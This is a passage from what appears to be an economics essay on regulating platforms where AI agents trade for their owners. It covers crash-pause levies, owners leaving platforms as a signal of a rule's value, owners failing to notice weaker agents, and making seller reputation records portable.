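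That calculation assumes all platforms benefit equally. A platform that would lose little in a crash could be worse off, but exempting such platforms would, as with the levy for the register, encourage others to claim falsely that they qualify. The regulator also needs a good estimate of the losses the system prevents. Severe crashes are rare, so the regulator has little data, and platforms that have more may not want to share data that would justify a higher charge.

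Tomašev and colleagues cite research on traffic control in which a planner that directly controlled most of the vehicles could not both satisfy individual rationality and withstand competition. The best total outcome required decentralized competition. The result concerns one model of traffic, but it is a reason not to assume that more central control always brings owners closer to the best outcome.

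#### What owners reveal by leaving

When owners can leave, a platform that imposes a bad rule loses customers. If a payment guarantee costs owners 3 per deal and saves them 2, they will move to a platform without it, and no regulator has to estimate either number. Owners can't escape a compulsory rule by switching platforms, so a mistake such as the one in the second column of the table can last for years.

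A platform's decision to leave is evidence about a rule's value only when the benefits go to members alone. In the first crash example, where the system costs every platform 1, a platform would leave a full agreement worth 4 to it because leaving saves another 0.95, so its departure would not show whether the rule was good. A regulator therefore needs other evidence about rules of this kind, and could, for instance, try a pause system in one sector and compare that sector with others. Tomašev and colleagues similarly suggest that developers in high-risk sectors might first have to test their agents in a market sealed off from the real economy. A compulsory rule could also expire unless a vote renewed it, as authorization does in the scheme by Chandra and colleagues, though every platform that hoped to benefit without paying would then oppose renewal.

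Owners also have to notice that a rule or an agent is serving them badly. Project Deal participants who had the weaker model mostly did not notice, even after seeing the results of all four markets. If that holds more widely, owners may stay with a poor agent or platform for a long time. Platforms could be required to tell owners how their prices compare with what others got for similar goods, to help them decide whether to leave.

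Even an owner who notices may find it too expensive to leave. In the example with credentials, a seller that is 95 percent reliable earns 95 per deal with its record and 65 without it. If the record exists only on one platform, that platform can raise its fee from 5 to almost 30 before the seller would do better without a record. If the seller can take its record to a competitor that charges 5, the first platform cannot charge much more than that. The permanent identifiers that Tomašev and colleagues describe would make records portable. A new platform might offer portability to attract sellers, but an established one would lose up to 25 per deal by doing so and would probably have to be compelled.
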